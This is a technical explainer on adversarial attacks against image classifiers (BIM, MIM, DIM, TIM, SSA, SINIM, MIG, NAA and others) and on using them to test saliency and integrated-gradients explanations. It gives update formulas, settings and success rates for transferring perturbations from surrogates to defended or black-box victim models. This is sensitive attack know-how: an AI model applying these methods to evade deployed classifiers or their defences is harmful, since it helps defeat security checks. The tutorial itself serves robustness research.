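Captum's tutorial normalises the truck image for FGSM but not for PGD. Putting the normalisation inside the model would prevent this mistake. A quick way to detect it would be to run the attack with a budget of zero and pass the result to the model exactly as for any other attacked image. The logits should match those of the clean image, so the truck logit should be 13.05.

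### What a broken attack does to a test of explanations

An attack that barely moves the input makes any heatmap look stable. If PGD returns the clean picture, the heatmaps before and after the attack are identical, even for an attribution method that assigns arbitrary but fixed scores. On the network with the multiplied logits, a saliency map of the truck probability is zero everywhere, so it would pass the test even though it doesn't show which pixels matter.

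The reversed step is harder to notice because the picture changes. The attack makes the model more confident that the picture shows a truck, so it passes the usual requirement that the prediction stay the same. The user then sees only how the heatmap behaves farther from the decision boundary, not nearer to it, where the heatmap may be less stable.

Captum's threshold leaves the pixels with the smallest gradients unchanged, and a saliency map based on the same gradient gives these pixels low scores. If they are mostly in the sky behind the truck, the attack doesn't test whether changing the sky would shift the heatmap. Without random starts, ten runs repeat the same attack, so ten matching heatmaps count as one comparison. Under an L2 limit, the sign step spreads a budget of 3 over a large image, changing each value by about 0.008, so a stable heatmap is little evidence of robustness to larger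 changes in a few pixels.

The normalisation mistake can also make a sound explanation look fragile. If the user compares the heatmap of the correctly normalised truck with that of the attacked raw image, much of the difference may come from the loss of contrast.

To catch these faults, the user can record how far each image moved in both norms and how much the logits changed. The user can also add random noise of the same size to the clean image and compute a third heatmap. If the logits hardly changed and the attack altered the heatmap no more than the noise did, the attack was no better a test than the noise. This comparison is useful even when the prediction stayed the same, because a failed attack can still change the attributions, as one study of tree ensembles found.

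## Making attacks transfer with MIM, DIM and TIM

Sometimes a tester cannot run a gradient attack on a model. A company may offer its classifier only as a web service that returns labels or probabilities, or the program may include a step with no usable gradient. Estimating gradients from the outputs usually takes many queries, so the tester may prefer to transfer a perturbation from a surrogate model.

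BIM's perturbations often fail to transfer to the victim model. MIM, DIM and TIM each change one part of BIM's update to improve transfer. These are the names used in ABE. In Torchattacks, the attacks are called MIFGSM, DIFGSM and TIFGSM.

### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced MIM in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They computed perturbations on Inception v3 and tested them on six other ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images that all seven networks classified correctly. The budget was 16/255, and the iterative attacks took ten steps. The table gives the share of images that fooled each network. Its last row covers three networks whose training data included adversarial examples computed on other networks.

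| Victim | FGSM | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate itself) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 4.8% to 11.3% | 4.1% to 7.5% | 7.8% to 15.2% |

BIM, unlike FGSM, fools the surrogate every time, but it fools the other networks less often than FGSM does. Its success on those networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

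Dong and colleagues explain this by comparing an attack to training. Training fits a model to data, and a model that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data. An attack fits a perturbation to a model, so transferring to a new model is like generalising to new data. FGSM underfits because its linear estimate of the loss is inaccurate over a large step. BIM overfits by climbing to a peak in the loss that may exist only in the surrogate. Networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries, so perturbations can transfer between them, but each network also has odd regions that the others lack.

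If poor transfer is like overfitting to the surrogate model, remedies for overfitting in training should help attacks too. MIM uses momentum, as many optimisers do when training networks, and DIM uses data augmentation. Attacking several surrogates at once is the counterpart of training on more data.

### MIM: accumulating gradients

MIM keeps a running sum of gradients, g, and steps in the direction of its signs:

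$$g^{t+1} = \mu\,g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

The sum starts at zero. At each step, the program computes the gradient at the current image and divides it by its L1 norm. It then multiplies the old sum by the decay factor μ, adds the normalised gradient and moves every pixel value by α. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) identifies this as BIM with heavy-ball momentum, a standard optimisation technique.

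The usual settings are an epsilon of 16/255, ten steps, a step size of epsilon divided by the number of steps, and a μ of 1. With μ at 0, MIM is the same as BIM. Dong and colleagues tried μ values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer was best at around 1, where every past gradient counts equally.

Suppose an image has two features with a budget of 3 each, and each attack takes three steps of size 1. All three gradients have the same sign for the first feature, but for the second feature, the second gradient has the opposite sign to the other two. For simplicity, both attacks use the same three gradients, although in practice the gradients would differ once the attacks reached different points.

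| Step | Gradient | Divided by its L1 norm | Running sum, μ = 1 | Total change, BIM | Total change, MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.03, 0.01) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.8, −0.2) | (1.55, 0.05) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (2.15, 0.45) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |

BIM reverses direction on the second feature at step 2, then undoes that change at step 3. MIM keeps moving the feature in the original direction because its sum for that feature is still slightly positive. With μ at 0.5, the sum would be 0.125 − 0.2 = −0.075, and MIM would reverse direction too.

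Without the normalisation, the second feature's sum at step 2 would be 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.19, and MIM would take the same steps as BIM. The slopes of the cross-entropy loss are tiny while the model is still confident, so gradients often grow like this during an attack, and without normalisation the early ones would barely affect the sum.

Dong and colleagues found that successive MIM steps on Inception v3 pointed in more similar directions than BIM's. They think this helps the attack escape the surrogate's odd regions. They also suggest, more simply, that steadier steps produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, which may itself help transfer. In the example, MIM's perturbation has an L2 norm of 4.2 and BIM's has 3.2, though both stay within the same L-infinity budget.

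Their tests under an L2 budget don't distinguish between the two explanations. They again set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, so an attack reached the full budget only if it moved in a straight line. Rescaling BIM's perturbations to the same length as MIM's would be a better test.

Attacking several surrogates together greatly improved transfer. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' logits, which worked better than averaging their probabilities or losses. With the other three ordinary networks as surrogates, MIM fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 69.8% from the best single surrogate. An ensemble version of MIM won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. The success rates here are for untargeted attacks, and targeted attacks transfer much less often.

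### DIM: resizing the input at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, started from data augmentation, in which a network trains on resized, cropped or rotated copies of its images so that it does not memorise the originals. Earlier work had also shown that simple transformations can make adversarial images harmless. DIM therefore applies a random transformation T before computing each gradient:

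$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(T(x^t;p),y)\big)\Big)$$

With probability p, T enlarges the 299-by-299 image to a random size below 330 and pads it with zeros to 330 by 330, placing it at random within the frame. Otherwise, T leaves the image unchanged. The random sizes and positions allow more than 10,000 versions of the same image, and each step draws a new one. The attack backpropagates through the resizing to get the gradient for each original pixel value, then applies the step to the original-size image. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping, but resizing and padding transferred best.

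The experiments used an epsilon of 15/255, a step size of 1/255, about 19 steps and a p of 0.5. The table shows results with Inception v3 as the surrogate, on 5,000 images that every network classified correctly.

| Victim | BIM | DIM | MIM | DIM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate itself) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Inception v4 | 14.8% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 63.9% |
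| Inception-ResNet v2 | 11.6% | 27.8% | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.9% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 1.5% to 3.3% | 2.8% to 5.5% | 4.7% to 8.9% | 7.0% to 14.3% |

DIM and MIM seem to fix different problems, since combining them works much better than using either alone. MIM fooled Inception v4 on 36.6% of images here but on 48.8% in the experiment that introduced it. The images, perturbation budget and step size all differed slightly, so success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

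Random resizing also helps the Carlini-Wagner attack, which transfers very badly. With κ at 10 and Inception v3 as the surrogate, resizing raised the attack's success rate on Inception v4 from 5.7% to 16.8%. The poor transfer is unsurprising because the attack keeps its change small, so the altered image isn't far past the surrogate's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie farther away.

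Xie and colleagues' main result comes from the defences in the same NIPS contest. On average, DIM with momentum fooled the networks 73.0% of the time and MIM 66.4%. This comparison understates the improvement in transfer because three of the six networks were among the surrogates, and both attacks fooled these over 90% of the time. On the three real defences, the average rose from 35.7% with MIM to 51.4% with DIM and momentum. The gain was largest, 24 percentage points, on a defence that itself resizes and pads images at random. It was 18 points on one that uses compression, rotation and other transformations, and only 5 on one that removes noise with a neural network.

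A higher p makes the perturbation transfer better but fools the surrogates less often. Xie and colleagues recommend a p of 1 when the victim is unlike any network the attacker has. That advice was for attacks on several networks at once, and it needs qualifying when the surrogate is a single adversarially trained network.

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compares MIM with and without random resizing on ImageNet, averaging the success rate over four victim models. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, resizing raised the rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. These rates include images the victims misclassify anyway, but that affects both versions equally.

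Jiang and Chen suggest a possible explanation: resizing always distorts the gradient somewhat, which is worthwhile only if there is noise to average away. Ordinary networks have noisy gradients, while those of adversarially trained networks are already fairly clean. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The effect also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, resizing still hurt the adversarially trained surrogates, but the ordinary one gained at most 3.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the differences were at most 1.5 points.

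For ImageNet, it is better to use an adversarially trained surrogate if one is available, and to turn resizing off when using it. Such a surrogate was better even with resizing on.

### TIM: smoothing the gradient

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) motivated TIM with heatmaps from class activation mapping, which highlights the image regions behind a convolutional network's prediction. Three ordinary networks had similar heatmaps, but four defended ones relied on different regions. A perturbation tuned to the surrogate's regions might therefore miss the ones a defended victim model uses.

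Their remedy is to find one perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image. If T_ij shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, the attack maximises a weighted sum of losses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i,j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\,L\big(T_{ij}(x+\delta),y\big)$$

With shifts of up to 7 pixels, this takes 15 × 15 = 225 gradients per step. Dong and colleagues replace them with a single gradient. They assume that a slightly shifted image produces nearly the same gradient as the original. Each of the 225 terms is then the same gradient map moved by a few pixels, and adding them up amounts to blurring the map with a kernel W, a small grid of weights:

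$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)$$

Blurring replaces each slope with a weighted average of itself and the slopes around it. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have slopes of 4, −1 and 3, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle slope becomes 1 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so the middle pixel moves in the same direction as its neighbours. The perturbation is therefore smoother than BIM's.

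TIM's shortcut of blurring the gradient is justified only to the extent that the gradient pattern stays in place while the image moves, which is questionable. If a network's output did not depend at all on an object's position, the gradient map would move with the image. Undoing the shift would then return the original map exactly, and averaging would not blur it. Dong and colleagues checked that the loss changes smoothly for shifts of up to 10 pixels, but this doesn't show that the gradient stays in place, so TIM's success in practice is a better argument for it.

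They tested it on eight defences, using 1,000 images, an epsilon of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6 grey levels. The first column uses Inception v3 alone as the surrogate, and the second uses four ordinary networks together. Each figure is the average success rate over the eight defences. The DIM attack here probably includes momentum, since it beats MIM on every defence.

| Attack | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
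|---|---|---|
| MIM | 14% | 46% |
| MIM with TIM | 30% | 73% |
| DIM | 20% | 62% |
| DIM with TIM | 41% | 82% |

The 82% success rate in the paper's abstract was achieved with four surrogates, and a tester with only one should expect far less. The defences tested date from 2019 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to performance against current ones. The relative gains are more informative, and TIM roughly doubled the success rate with one surrogate.

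These results fit the idea that defended networks use different regions, but they do not test it. Another possibility is that smooth perturbations survive defences that filter the image. That can't be the whole explanation, because TIM also helped against adversarially trained networks that don't filter anything. With one surrogate, its gain was smallest against JPEG compression, one of the filtering defences.

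The kernel's weights should fall with distance from the centre. With DIM and one surrogate, the attack fooled one of the adversarially trained networks on 46.9% of images using a Gaussian kernel, compared with 32.6% using a uniform kernel. Success levelled off at a kernel size of about 15 by 15. For ordinary victims, Dong and colleagues used a 7-by-7 kernel, because ordinary networks already rely on similar regions.

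These sizes suit ImageNet images. On a CIFAR-10 image 32 pixels wide, a 15-by-15 kernel would cover nearly half the width, so 3 by 3 is probably a better first choice. The paper specifies the kernel's standard deviation in two conflicting ways, which matters to anyone writing their own kernel. For the 15-by-15 kernel, the formula σ = k/√3 gives 4.0 pixels, while the stated radius of three standard deviations gives 2.3. Torchattacks uses a radius of three standard deviations by default.

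### One update with all three

The attacks combine easily because they change different parts of the update:

$$\tilde g^{\,t} = W * \nabla_x L\big(T(x^t;p),y\big), \qquad g^{t+1} = \mu\,g^t + \frac{\tilde g^{\,t}}{\|\tilde g^{\,t}\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

At each step, the program does the following:

1. Resize and pad the current image with probability p, then compute the gradient for the original pixels.
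2. Blur the gradient with the kernel.
3. Divide it by its L1 norm and add it to the decayed sum of past gradients.
4. Move each pixel value by α according to the sign of the sum, and clip the image to the budget and the valid pixel range.

Setting p to 0 removes DIM, a 1-by-1 kernel removes TIM, and a μ of 0 removes MIM. With all three removed, the attack is BIM. The full version still computes one gradient per step, so ten steps take about as much compute as ten steps of BIM.

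In Torchattacks, the class `TIFGSM` combines MIM, DIM and TIM if the user passes `decay=1.0` and `diversity_prob=0.7`. By default, its decay is 0, which turns momentum off, and it applies random resizing with a probability of 0.5. For TIM alone, `diversity_prob` should be 0. `DIFGSM` also has a default decay of 0, whereas `MIFGSM` uses 1, so comparing the three classes at their defaults would mix up the effects of momentum, resizing and smoothing.

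The default `resize_rate` is 0.9. Jiang and Chen describe this newer form of resizing, which shrinks the image to a fraction of its width and pads it back to its original size. Unlike the original method, which enlarges the image, it suits networks that accept only one input size.

### What they add to a test of explanations

The experiments with MIM, DIM and TIM measured wrong predictions, not changes in heatmaps, so the attacks' value for testing explanations is an inference from how they work.

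Transfer matters most when the user has no access to the victim's gradients. This also rules out saliency maps and integrated gradients, but the user can still compute an attribution from outputs alone, for example by removing one square of the image at a time. The user can then test that attribution with a perturbation from a surrogate, which is more targeted than random noise. As in the earlier tests, the user should keep only the images on which the victim's prediction stays the same and its probabilities barely change.

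A user with access to the gradients can run the three attacks directly on the model being studied. MIM's steadier path should make the intermediate images easier to interpret, because fewer pixels move back and forth. If the heatmap changes partway along the path, the user can relate the change to the distance travelled. However, MIM's perturbations tend to be longer in L2 than BIM's at the same epsilon, so a larger heatmap change under MIM may only reflect the longer perturbation. Comparing the two attacks at equal L2 lengths controls for this difference.

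DIM favours perturbations that still work after the image changes size or position. If a heatmap shifts under such a perturbation, the shift is less likely to depend on exact pixel alignment. To check, the user can resize the clean and attacked images in the same way and recompute both heatmaps. If the heatmaps now agree, the original difference did depend on alignment. Because DIM is random, the user should fix the random seed or repeat the attack several times.

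TIM lets the user see how a heatmap responds to smooth changes across groups of pixels instead of fine speckle, which is useful because saliency maps are often noisy at the level of single pixels. When comparing the attack with random noise, the user should blur the noise with the same kernel and then rescale it to the same L2 norm as the attack's perturbation. Otherwise, a difference between the heatmaps may come from the perturbation's smoothness rather than its direction.

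Dong and colleagues designed TIM to fool networks that appear to rely on different parts of an image. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show that the surrogate and the victim rely on the same parts, and a heatmap from the surrogate cannot replace one from the victim.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttEXplore* that transfer attacks are well suited to computing attributions because the decision boundaries they find are less overfitted and therefore more accurate. This is plausible if overfitting means following noise in the gradient. But an attribution should explain one model, including its peculiarities. If the truck classifier depends on a texture that other networks ignore, an attack designed to transfer may avoid that texture, and the heatmap may give it too little weight.

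## Changing frequencies with SSA, and the toolkit's other transfer attacks

SSA, the Spectrum Simulation Attack, alters the image before computing each gradient, as DIM does, but changes the image's frequencies instead of its size. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, designed it because they thought networks rely on similar parts of an image but on different frequencies.

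### An image as a sum of wave patterns

Low frequencies are gradual changes of brightness across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of d values as a sum of d cosine patterns, from a constant up to the fastest alternation the row can hold. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. For one colour channel x of a square image, the transform is

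$$X = A\,x\,A^{\top}, \qquad A_{kn} = c_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k(2n+1)}{2d}\Big), \qquad c_0=\sqrt{\tfrac1d},\quad c_{k>0}=\sqrt{\tfrac2d}$$

The matrix A is orthogonal, so the transform loses nothing, and AᵀXA gives the image back.

SSA multiplies each coefficient by its own random factor and transforms the result back. Suppose a row has the values 40, 80, 60 and 140. The coefficient of the constant pattern (½, ½, ½, ½) is half the sum of the values, or 160. The coefficient of the full-cycle pattern (½, −½, −½, ½) is ½(40 − 80 − 60 + 140) = 20.

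| Pattern | Coefficient | Random factor | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 160.0 | 1.1 | 176.0 |
| Half a cycle | −59.9 | 0.6 | −35.9 |
| One cycle | 20.0 | 1.4 | 28.0 |
| One and a half cycles | −40.1 | 0.8 | −32.1 |

The inverse transform turns the new coefficients into 69.8, 85.2, 62.8 and 134.2. The row still rises, dips and rises again, but the contrasts are weaker and the average has gone up by 10%, from 80 to 88. In a colour image, each channel has a different factor for the constant pattern, which helps explain why Long and colleagues' transformed images have odd colours but recognisable content.

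### The steps of SSA

At each iteration, SSA makes N altered copies of the current image. For each copy, it adds random noise ξ to the pixels, applies the DCT to the whole image, multiplies the coefficients by a grid of random factors M, and transforms back:

$$\mathcal T(x) = A^{\top}\Big(\big(A(x+\xi)A^{\top}\big)\odot M\Big)A, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I), \quad M_{kl}\sim\mathcal U(1-\rho,\,1+\rho)$$

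The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The program computes the loss on each copy and takes the gradient with respect to the unaltered image. It then averages the N gradients and takes an ordinary BIM step:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{x}L\big(\mathcal T_i(x^t),y\big)\Big)\Big)$$

SSA usually uses the same budget and number of steps as MIM, with 20 copies, a ρ of 0.5 and a σ of 16 grey levels. At this ρ, the random factors lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Long and colleagues found that transfer was best at a ρ of 0.5 and improved only slowly beyond 20 copies.

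An attack with these settings computes 200 gradients per image, compared with 10 for BIM, MIM or DIM. On a 2020-era graphics card, it took 1.9 seconds per image with Inception v3 as the surrogate and 3.8 seconds with Inception-ResNet v2. The transforms took about 0.6 seconds in both cases.

The noise and the factors affect different parts of the spectrum. In a channel of 299 by 299 pixels with an average value of 120, the constant pattern has a coefficient of 299 × 120 = 35,880, so a factor of 0.5 or 1.5 changes it by 17,940. Most high-frequency coefficients in a photograph are small, so the factors barely alter them. The noise typically changes every coefficient by about 16, because an orthogonal transform spreads it evenly. That is negligible next to the low-frequency coefficients but can be much larger than the high-frequency ones. This fits Long and colleagues' finding that the noise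 and the factors each improve transfer.

Zhu and colleagues borrow the transformation for AttEXplore, but their equation draws the random factor from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, while SSA uses a uniform distribution. They also set σ to 16. Taken literally, this would make almost half of the factors negative and most of them huge, which would destroy the image. But as in SSA, their settings include a "mask control parameter" ρ of 0.5 and describe σ as the standard deviation of the noise. The equation is therefore probably a slip, and the uniform distribution is the better choice for a reimplementation. Even a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 would make about 2% of the factors negative, which swaps the light and dark parts of the corresponding patterns.

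### Why rescaling frequencies imitates another model

Suppose a linear model adds the second and fourth coefficients of the four-value row. It outputs −100 for the original row and −68 for the rescaled one. A model that weighted the two coefficients by 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 1 and 1 would output −68 for the original row. Rescaling the input's coefficients is therefore equivalent to changing how strongly the model responds to each frequency. Each copy in SSA acts as a new surrogate, so one network can partly replace an ensemble.

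To compare real networks, Long and colleagues define the spectrum saliency map, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the DCT coefficients. Because A is orthogonal, this map is the DCT of the ordinary gradient:

$$S = \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = A\,(\nabla_x L)\,A^{\top}$$

The spectrum saliency map contains the same information as the ordinary gradient but arranges it by frequency instead of position. Averaged over many images, the maps of four ImageNet networks, one of them adversarially trained, showed clearly different patterns. Averaging the surrogate's map over SSA's altered copies produced a pattern that covered almost everything in the other networks' maps, while earlier pixel transformations covered less.

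This comparison is by eye, with no measure of how similar the maps are. Long and colleagues also argue that the ordinary gradient is an unreliable basis for comparison, because mirroring an image changes it greatly but hardly affects the spectrum saliency map. This stability comes partly from the transform, since mirroring reverses the sign of every second horizontal coefficient without changing its size, regardless of the network.

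Earlier work supports the idea that networks are sensitive to different frequencies. Long and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary networks were very sensitive to high-frequency noise. Adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to it, but low-frequency perturbations still fooled them. A high-frequency perturbation would therefore transfer poorly from an ordinary surrogate to an adversarially trained victim.

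They also prove that SSA changes the surrogate's spectrum saliency map. The altered map can be written exactly as

$$S' = M\odot\Big(A\,\nabla L\big(\mathcal T(x)\big)\,A^{\top}\Big)$$

so the attack multiplies each frequency's slope by a random factor and also measures the slopes at a different image. The proof shows that the map changes, but not that it moves closer to the map of any real victim.

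The random factors average 1, so over many copies their direct effect on the gradient cancels out. In a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, SSA would recover the plain gradient. Any gain from SSA must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity, which makes the gradient differ from one altered copy to another.

The best evidence for working with frequencies is an ablation by Long and colleagues. When they removed the DCT and applied the random factors to individual pixels, the average success rate with Inception v3 as the surrogate fell by 15 percentage points. Splitting the image into small blocks before the transform, as JPEG compression does, also made the attack less effective. Both results suggest that it helps to change patterns that extend across the whole image.

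### SSA's original results

Long and colleagues tested SSA on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The table shows success rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Variance tuning is another transfer attack that averages over nearby images. Like SINIM, it includes momentum.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 1 | 48.3% | 38.2% | 31.8% |
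| MIM | 1 | 50.6% | 47.2% | 40.6% |
| SSA | 20 | 65.0% | 58.9% | 50.3% |
| Variance tuning | about 20 | 75.0% | 69.6% | 62.7% |
| SINIM | 5 | 76.0% | 75.8% | 67.7% |
| SSA with momentum | 20 | 88.2% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Momentum adds more than 20 points to SSA, so it is worth turning on for transfer. SSA with momentum beats variance tuning by 13 to 18 points, and this is the fairest comparison because the two attacks use about the same number of gradients.

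Adding SSA to a combination of MIM, DIM and TIM also raised the average success rate against nine defences from 39.0% to 74.7%. The paper's headline figure of 95.4% comes from combining SSA with four other techniques and using four surrogates at once. All the victims in the table are convolutional networks from 2017 or earlier, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### SINIM and MIG: gradients from darkened copies

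Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, made two changes to MIM. SINIM, which they call SI-NI-FGSM, first moves the image a little way along the running sum of past gradients. It then averages the gradients from m progressively darker copies:

$$\tilde x^{\,t} = x^t+\alpha\mu g^t, \qquad \bar g^{\,t} = \frac1m\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_x L\Big(\frac{\tilde x^{\,t}}{2^i},\,y\Big)$$

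The rest of the update is MIM's, with this average in place of the plain gradient.

The first change, the look-ahead, comes from Nesterov's method in optimisation. If momentum is about to carry the image too far, the gradient at the point ahead can correct it. Taken literally, though, the formula has almost no effect, because MIM divides each gradient by its L1 norm, which for a 299-by-299 colour image is a sum over 268,203 values. Even after nine steps, the look-ahead would move a pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of a grey level on average. The attack needs to divide by the gradient's mean absolute value instead, which makes the look-ahead large enough to matter and leaves MIM's own steps the same. Lin and colleagues' program presumably does this, since they found that the look-ahead improved transfer.

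Lin and colleagues based the darkened copies on an experiment in which they multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2. The average loss of four networks stayed nearly constant for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. With the usual m of 5, the darkest copy has a factor of 1/16 (0.0625), below the range they tested, but the copies still bring most of the benefit. When attacks were transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the look-ahead with momentum succeeded on 52.6% of images, and adding the copies raised this to 76.0%. Darkening is a special case of SSA's rescaling in which every frequency has the same factor.

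MIG, or Momentum Integrated Gradient, replaces MIM's gradient with integrated gradients scores for the correct class. It then steps against their signs to lower that class's output:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu g^t+\frac{\mathrm{IG}(x^t)}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x^t)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

Each step of MIG needs one gradient for every point sampled on the line from the reference image. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which uses MIG to attack robust models, reports that MIG's designers found a μ of 1 worked best.

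*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) links MIG to a property of integrated gradients called implementation invariance, which means that the scores depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. This property is a weak explanation for better transfer, because the plain gradient also has it and the surrogate and victim do not compute the same function.

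With a black reference, the points on the line are darkened copies of the image, as in SINIM. A pixel's score is its value times the average slope over these copies, so the score of any pixel that isn't black has the same sign as the average slope. MIG and SINIM therefore average gradients over similar images, with different spacing and weights.

The averaging seems to help. In experiments from *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, MIG fooled Inception v3 on 52.2% of images, compared with 36.8% for MIM. The gain was smaller on a vision transformer, from 17.4% with MIM to 21.8% with MIG.

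*Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (2024) points out that an explanation depends on the size of the integrated gradients scores, whereas an attack such as MIG depends mainly on their signs. A successful MIG attack is therefore little evidence that an integrated gradients heatmap ranks the pixels correctly.

### NAA: attacking the neurons that matter

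The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) targets a middle layer of the network. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that different networks share many of their important features, so disrupting those features in the surrogate should also harm the victim. Some earlier attacks tried to distort every neuron in the layer as much as possible, but this also weakens neurons that count against the correct class, which an attacker wants to strengthen.

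NAA first estimates how much each neuron contributes to the correct class's output F. If h_j is the neuron's activation for the image x and h′_j its activation for a black image x′, its attribution is approximately

$$A_j \approx (h_j-h'_j)\cdot\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\Big(x'+\tfrac kn(x-x')\Big)$$

The attack then changes the image to minimise a weighted total of these attributions:

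$$W = \sum_{A_j\ge 0} f_p(A_j)\;-\;\gamma\sum_{A_j<0} f_n(-A_j)$$

The functions f_p and f_n let the attacker weight large and small attributions differently, and γ sets the weight of negative attributions. If both functions leave their inputs unchanged and γ is 1, W is the sum of the attributions. For two neurons with attributions of 6 and −2, W is 4, and the attack lowers it by weakening the first neuron's contribution or making the second's more negative.

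The program computes the average slopes once, on the clean image. After that, each MIM step needs only the new activations and one gradient of W. With 50 points on the line and ten steps, the attack takes 60 gradients, compared with 200 for SSA.

An exact attribution would require a separate gradient for every neuron at every point on the line. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would take nearly a million gradient operations per point. To avoid this, they assume that the gradients before the layer are uncorrelated, along the line, with the gradients after it. Their only justification is their claim that the two parts of a network are independent in most traditional models.

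The assumption fails, for example, when a neuron computes h = x², the output is F = h², and x goes from 0 to 1. The exact attribution is 1, the full change in the output, but the formula gives 2/3 because the slopes of both parts increase together along the line. Unlike the exact attributions, the approximate ones may not satisfy completeness. A rough ranking may be enough for an attack, but it would be a poor basis for explaining the layer.

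Zhang and colleagues compared NAA with FIA, which weights neurons by their activations and gradients without integrating from a black image. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, NAA's success rate was 1.8 to 5.5 points higher than FIA's on three ordinary networks and 8 to 14 points higher on five adversarially trained ones. The follow-up *DANAA* (2023) replaces NAA's straight path with a curved one that the attack creates, and reports a further average gain of about 7%.

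### SIA and GRA: more ways to average

SIA, the structure invariant attack, changes different parts of the image in different ways. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) observes that attacks tend to transfer better when their transformed images are more varied. SIA splits the image into blocks B₁, …, B_K and applies an independently chosen random transformation τ to each:

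$$\mathcal T(x) = \big[\tau_1(B_1),\,\dots,\,\tau_K(B_K)\big], \qquad \bar g = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(\mathcal T_i(x),y\big)$$

The blocks stay in place, so the image keeps its overall layout even if individual blocks look odd. In SSA, by contrast, each factor alters one pattern across the whole image. Both attacks compute one gradient per copy at each step.

GRA, the Gradient Relevance Attack, samples points near the current image and computes their average gradient ḡ. It then mixes this average with the current gradient g, according to how well the two agree:

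$$\hat g = s\,g+(1-s)\,\bar g, \qquad s = \frac{g\cdot\bar g}{\|g\|_2\,\|\bar g\|_2}$$

When s is 0.9, the directions nearly match and the attack mostly follows the current gradient. When s is 0.1, the current gradient is probably specific to that point, so the attack relies on the neighbours' gradients. GRA also has a decay indicator, which penalises changes of sign between successive steps.

### Testing explanations by frequency

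A heatmap shows where a model is sensitive, but not whether it uses the broad shape or the fine texture at that spot. The DCT can supply the missing information. Integrated gradients works on DCT coefficients as well as pixels, and completeness still holds because an orthogonal transform preserves the products that the method adds up:

$$\sum_j (x_j-x'_j)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k (X_k-X'_k)\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_k}$$

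The user therefore gets a second set of scores, one for each frequency, with the same total as the first. If most of the truck logit comes from high frequencies, a heatmap concentrated on the cab may reflect the paint's texture rather than the cab's shape.

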